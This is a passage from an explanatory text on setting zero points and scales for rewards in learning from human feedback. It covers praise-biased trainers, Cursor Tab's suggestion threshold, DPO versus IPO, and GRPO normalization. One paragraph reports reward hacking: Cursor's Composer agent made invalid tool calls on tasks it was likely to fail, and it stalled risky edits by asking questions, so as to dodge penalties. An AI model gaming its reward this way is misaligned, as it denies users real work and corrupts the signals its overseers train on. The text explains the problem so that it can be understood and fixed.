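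Advise uses only the sign of a score, so a shift affects it only if the sign changes. If a trainer's kindness turns a −0.5 into a +0.5, Advise counts the criticism as approval.

### Trainers who mostly praise

People's scores are often shifted in this way. In Knox and Stone's records, nearly every trainer gave more praise than criticism, even when the agent played badly. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked whether a robot's appearance strengthens this bias toward praise. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Each person judged four recordings of the robot with a cute face and four with a plainer one. Half of the recordings showed successes and half clear failures.

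People gave the cute-faced robot an average of 2.65 positive scores for each negative one, and the other robot 1.71. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test), and the ratios varied widely from person to person. The overall lean towards praise is more believable because it matches earlier studies, although even a failed attempt can contain steps that deserve praise.

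If praise scores +1, criticism scores −1, and the ratio of praise to criticism is 2.65, the average score is about +0.45. Subtracting that average would turn praise into +0.55 and criticism into −1.45, so each criticism would count for more than each instance of praise. But the average also rises when the robot improves, and one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the trainer is lenient or the robot is performing well.

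Eggers and colleagues tried a different correction in a small grid game. When a person's praise conflicts too often with the game's own reward, their program randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. With two thirds of the feedback positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 in ten episodes, while the modified version did better but stayed below 0. The test was very small, and the method needs a task reward to check the trainer against, which a designer could also train on directly.

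### Setting the zero point for code suggestions

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training its model with policy gradients on which suggestions users accept. They illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

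0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. These numbers are only an example. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and also took into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

If an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a, a rejected one earns −b, and showing nothing earns 0, the model should make a suggestion when the probability of acceptance is above b/(a + b). Doubling both rewards leaves this threshold unchanged, but adding a constant to both changes it because showing nothing still earns 0. For example, adding 0.25 to rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 gives 1 and 0, and the model should then suggest something whenever there is any chance of acceptance.

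A developer could instead treat acceptance as a value to predict, and hide any suggestion whose predicted chance of being accepted is too low. Cursor's developers believe that GitHub Copilot did this in 2022, with a cutoff of 15 percent. Such a cutoff is easy to change later, whereas the direction rule builds the threshold into the model. Cursor chose policy gradients because it wanted a model that would avoid producing bad suggestions in the first place.

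Cursor's new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected. A well-placed zero point should have this effect, but Cursor did not report a test that separates the effect of the reward from the effects of other changes to the model.

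Cursor later had trouble with the zero point when training its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases, an outcome that should have been penalized received a reward of 0, which was better than the likely result of trying.

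### When the preference always goes the same way

Comparisons have no zero point to get wrong, but they don't specify how far apart two responses should be. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), and its slope, −βσ(−βh), is never 0. As in reward-model training, the updates cancel only if judges disagree. If one judge in a hundred disagrees with the rest, the updates cancel at h = 4.6/β, and if none does, DPO keeps widening the gap.

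In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that when every judge prefers the same response, the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of 0, however strong the KL penalty is. Small samples make unanimity common. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one judgement per pair has no disagreement. Training a separate reward model may reduce the problem in practice, because the model usually does not fit the data completely and its scores stay finite.

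Their alternative is IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). Its fixed margin comes from a derivation in four steps:

1. Take a response's reward to be its win rate, w(y), which is the probability that people prefer it to a randomly chosen response. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the reward stays finite even if everyone agrees.
2. Under a KL penalty, the best policy has a gap of h(y,y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)] / β, because Z cancels. A squared loss can train the model towards this gap.
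3. Nobody knows the win rates, but a single judgement, written as 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, can replace w(y) − w(y′) in the loss. Since h is one term for y minus one term for y′, only each response's average result matters, and the loss changes only by a constant.
4. Each pair counts once in each order. The two losses average to ½[(h − 1/β)² + h²], which equals (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

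IPO therefore trains every gap towards 1/(2β). Suppose the reference policy chooses each of two responses half the time, and people always prefer the first. The best policy under IPO chooses the first response 51 percent of the time at β = 10, 62 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 0.1. Under DPO, that share goes to 100 percent at all three values of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations with three or four actions. They did not train a language model, so their tests support the mathematics but don't show that IPO gives better answers.

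A drawback of IPO's target is that it sets the same margin for every judgement, whether the better response is slightly clearer or the worse one is dangerous. If several people judge the same pair, disagreement reduces the target margin. When three in four prefer one response, the target is half what it would be if everyone agreed. With only one judgement per pair, the target doesn't reflect the strength of the preference.

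A fixed margin can also be too small to correct the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, the trained model still favours it when the IPO loss reaches 0. Suppose the rejected response starts out 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a log-probability difference of about 3. At β = 0.5 the margin is 1, so the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely after training. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the margin to 5 and corrects this pair, but in every near-tie it also multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the other by about 150.

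### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO cancels both kinds of change within each group of responses. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes a shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a change of scale. For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the formulas that Deng and colleagues give for the resulting weights simplify to √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one:

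| Success rate | Mean subtracted: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong | GRPO's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.10 / −0.90 | +0.33 / −3.00 | 3.3 |
| 50% | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 2 |
| 10% | +0.90 / −0.10 | +3.00 / −0.33 | 3.3 |

The division changes how much one question counts compared with another, but not the balance between right and wrong answers to the same question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get the largest multipliers. The paper's method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division because the gradient of the average reward does not contain it.

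The main experiment on Dr. GRPO does not isolate this change, because the method also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. In GRPO, that division weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. The clearest result was that wrong answers became shorter, probably because of the change to the length term.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to questions that the model gets right half the time, even though GRPO uses a larger multiplier for extreme questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a question is the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards under GRPO and by its square under Dr. GRPO. These factors are 0.5 and 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent, and 0.3 and 0.09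 at 10 or 90 percent, so the weight falls off more slowly under GRPO.

The two methods also have different objectives. Dr. GRPO increases the average of p, the success rate on each question, while GRPO with large groups increases the average of 2 arcsin √p, which gives more weight to progress near 0 and 100 percent. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, so the choice matters mainly while the model is still learning or if it cannot learn them all.

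Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. The hardest quarter reached a success rate of 99 percent with GRPO and 88 percent with Dr. GRPO. However, GRPO's steps are at least twice as long at the same learning rate, so some of this gap may come from faster learning overall.

The main defence of the division is that it acts as an adaptive step size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the gradient changes more slowly on questions whose rewards vary less, so the learner can safely take longer steps on them. The proof that GRPO learns faster assumes that training on one question does not affect others, and the paper's measurements suggest that this assumption becomes less accurate as training goes on.

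In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, subtracting each question's mean reward and then dividing by the standard deviation gave higher training accuracy than subtracting the mean alone. By step 300, the difference was about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

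Other comparisons are also mixed. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch and not dividing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, found that leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable when nearly all the rewards were the same, as on easy questions. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which controls the overall scale without giving each question its own multiplier.

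The objection is stronger for graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so a difference that may be noise counts as much as a large one. Models in this study learned faster when advantages were multiplied by 6 instead of divided by the standard deviation. Multiplying by 6 also gives longer steps than dividing whenever the standard deviation is above 1/6, which may explain part of the improvement.

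One bad score can also distort a whole group. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so that right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A fault in the scoring program then gives one wrong answer a reward of 100. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits that answer's advantage to 2.65, but the four right answers now have −0.36 and the other three wrong ones −0.40. Training then makes the right answers less likely and hardly distinguishes them from the other wrong ones. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that, in general, this division hides the size of an outlier but spreads its effect across the group.

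When rewards are right-or-wrong and come from a reliable checker, dividing out the size of their differences is reasonable and sometimes helps on hard questions. The case for keeping the size is stronger with graded scores from people or a reward model, because the size of a difference between those scores often means something.

### What each remedy discards

Suppose two people watch the same three actions. A kind trainer scores them +9, +8 and +1, and a strict trainer gives +1, 0 and −7. Their scores differ only by a shift of 8. The table shows what four remedies would make of them:

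| Remedy | Kind trainer | Strict trainer | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the sign | +1, +1, +1 | +1, 0, −1 | The size of every score |
| Use ranks | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | The level of the scores and the size of the gaps |
| Normalize each person's scores | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 | The person's average and spread |
| Ask how much better one action is | "slightly", then "much" | "slightly", then "much" | The level of the scores and fine differences |

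**Keeping only the sign**, as Deep COACH does with its scores of −1, 0 and +1, protects the learner from extreme scores but relies entirely on the trainer's zero point being right. The kind trainer's scores all become +1. GRPO has a similar effect with groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

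**Ranks and quantiles** correct both the scale and the zero point, so they are a good choice when people agree on the order of actions but use numbers differently. However, they lose the size of the differences, treating the step from +9 to +8 like the step from +8 to +1. QRPO's quantiles also lose this information, but they show where a response stands among the reference policy's typical responses.

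**Normalizing each person's scores** keeps the relative size of the gaps, so it is the most informative remedy in this example. But it assumes that everyone judged behaviour of similar quality. If a third person watched a much better robot and gave +9, +9 and +8, the +8 would become −1.41, about the same as the worst action in the table. Normalizing over a whole session also hides general improvement during the session and does not correct for standards that rose in that time.

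**Asking judges how strong their preference is**, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, takes more of their time but collects information that the other remedies can only estimate from the scores. It could also give IPO a larger margin for "much better" than for "slightly better". People may still use these words differently, and the gap between two bad actions can be the same as the gap between two good ones. To tell whether any of the actions is good enough, a learner still needs a rating with a clearly explained zero.
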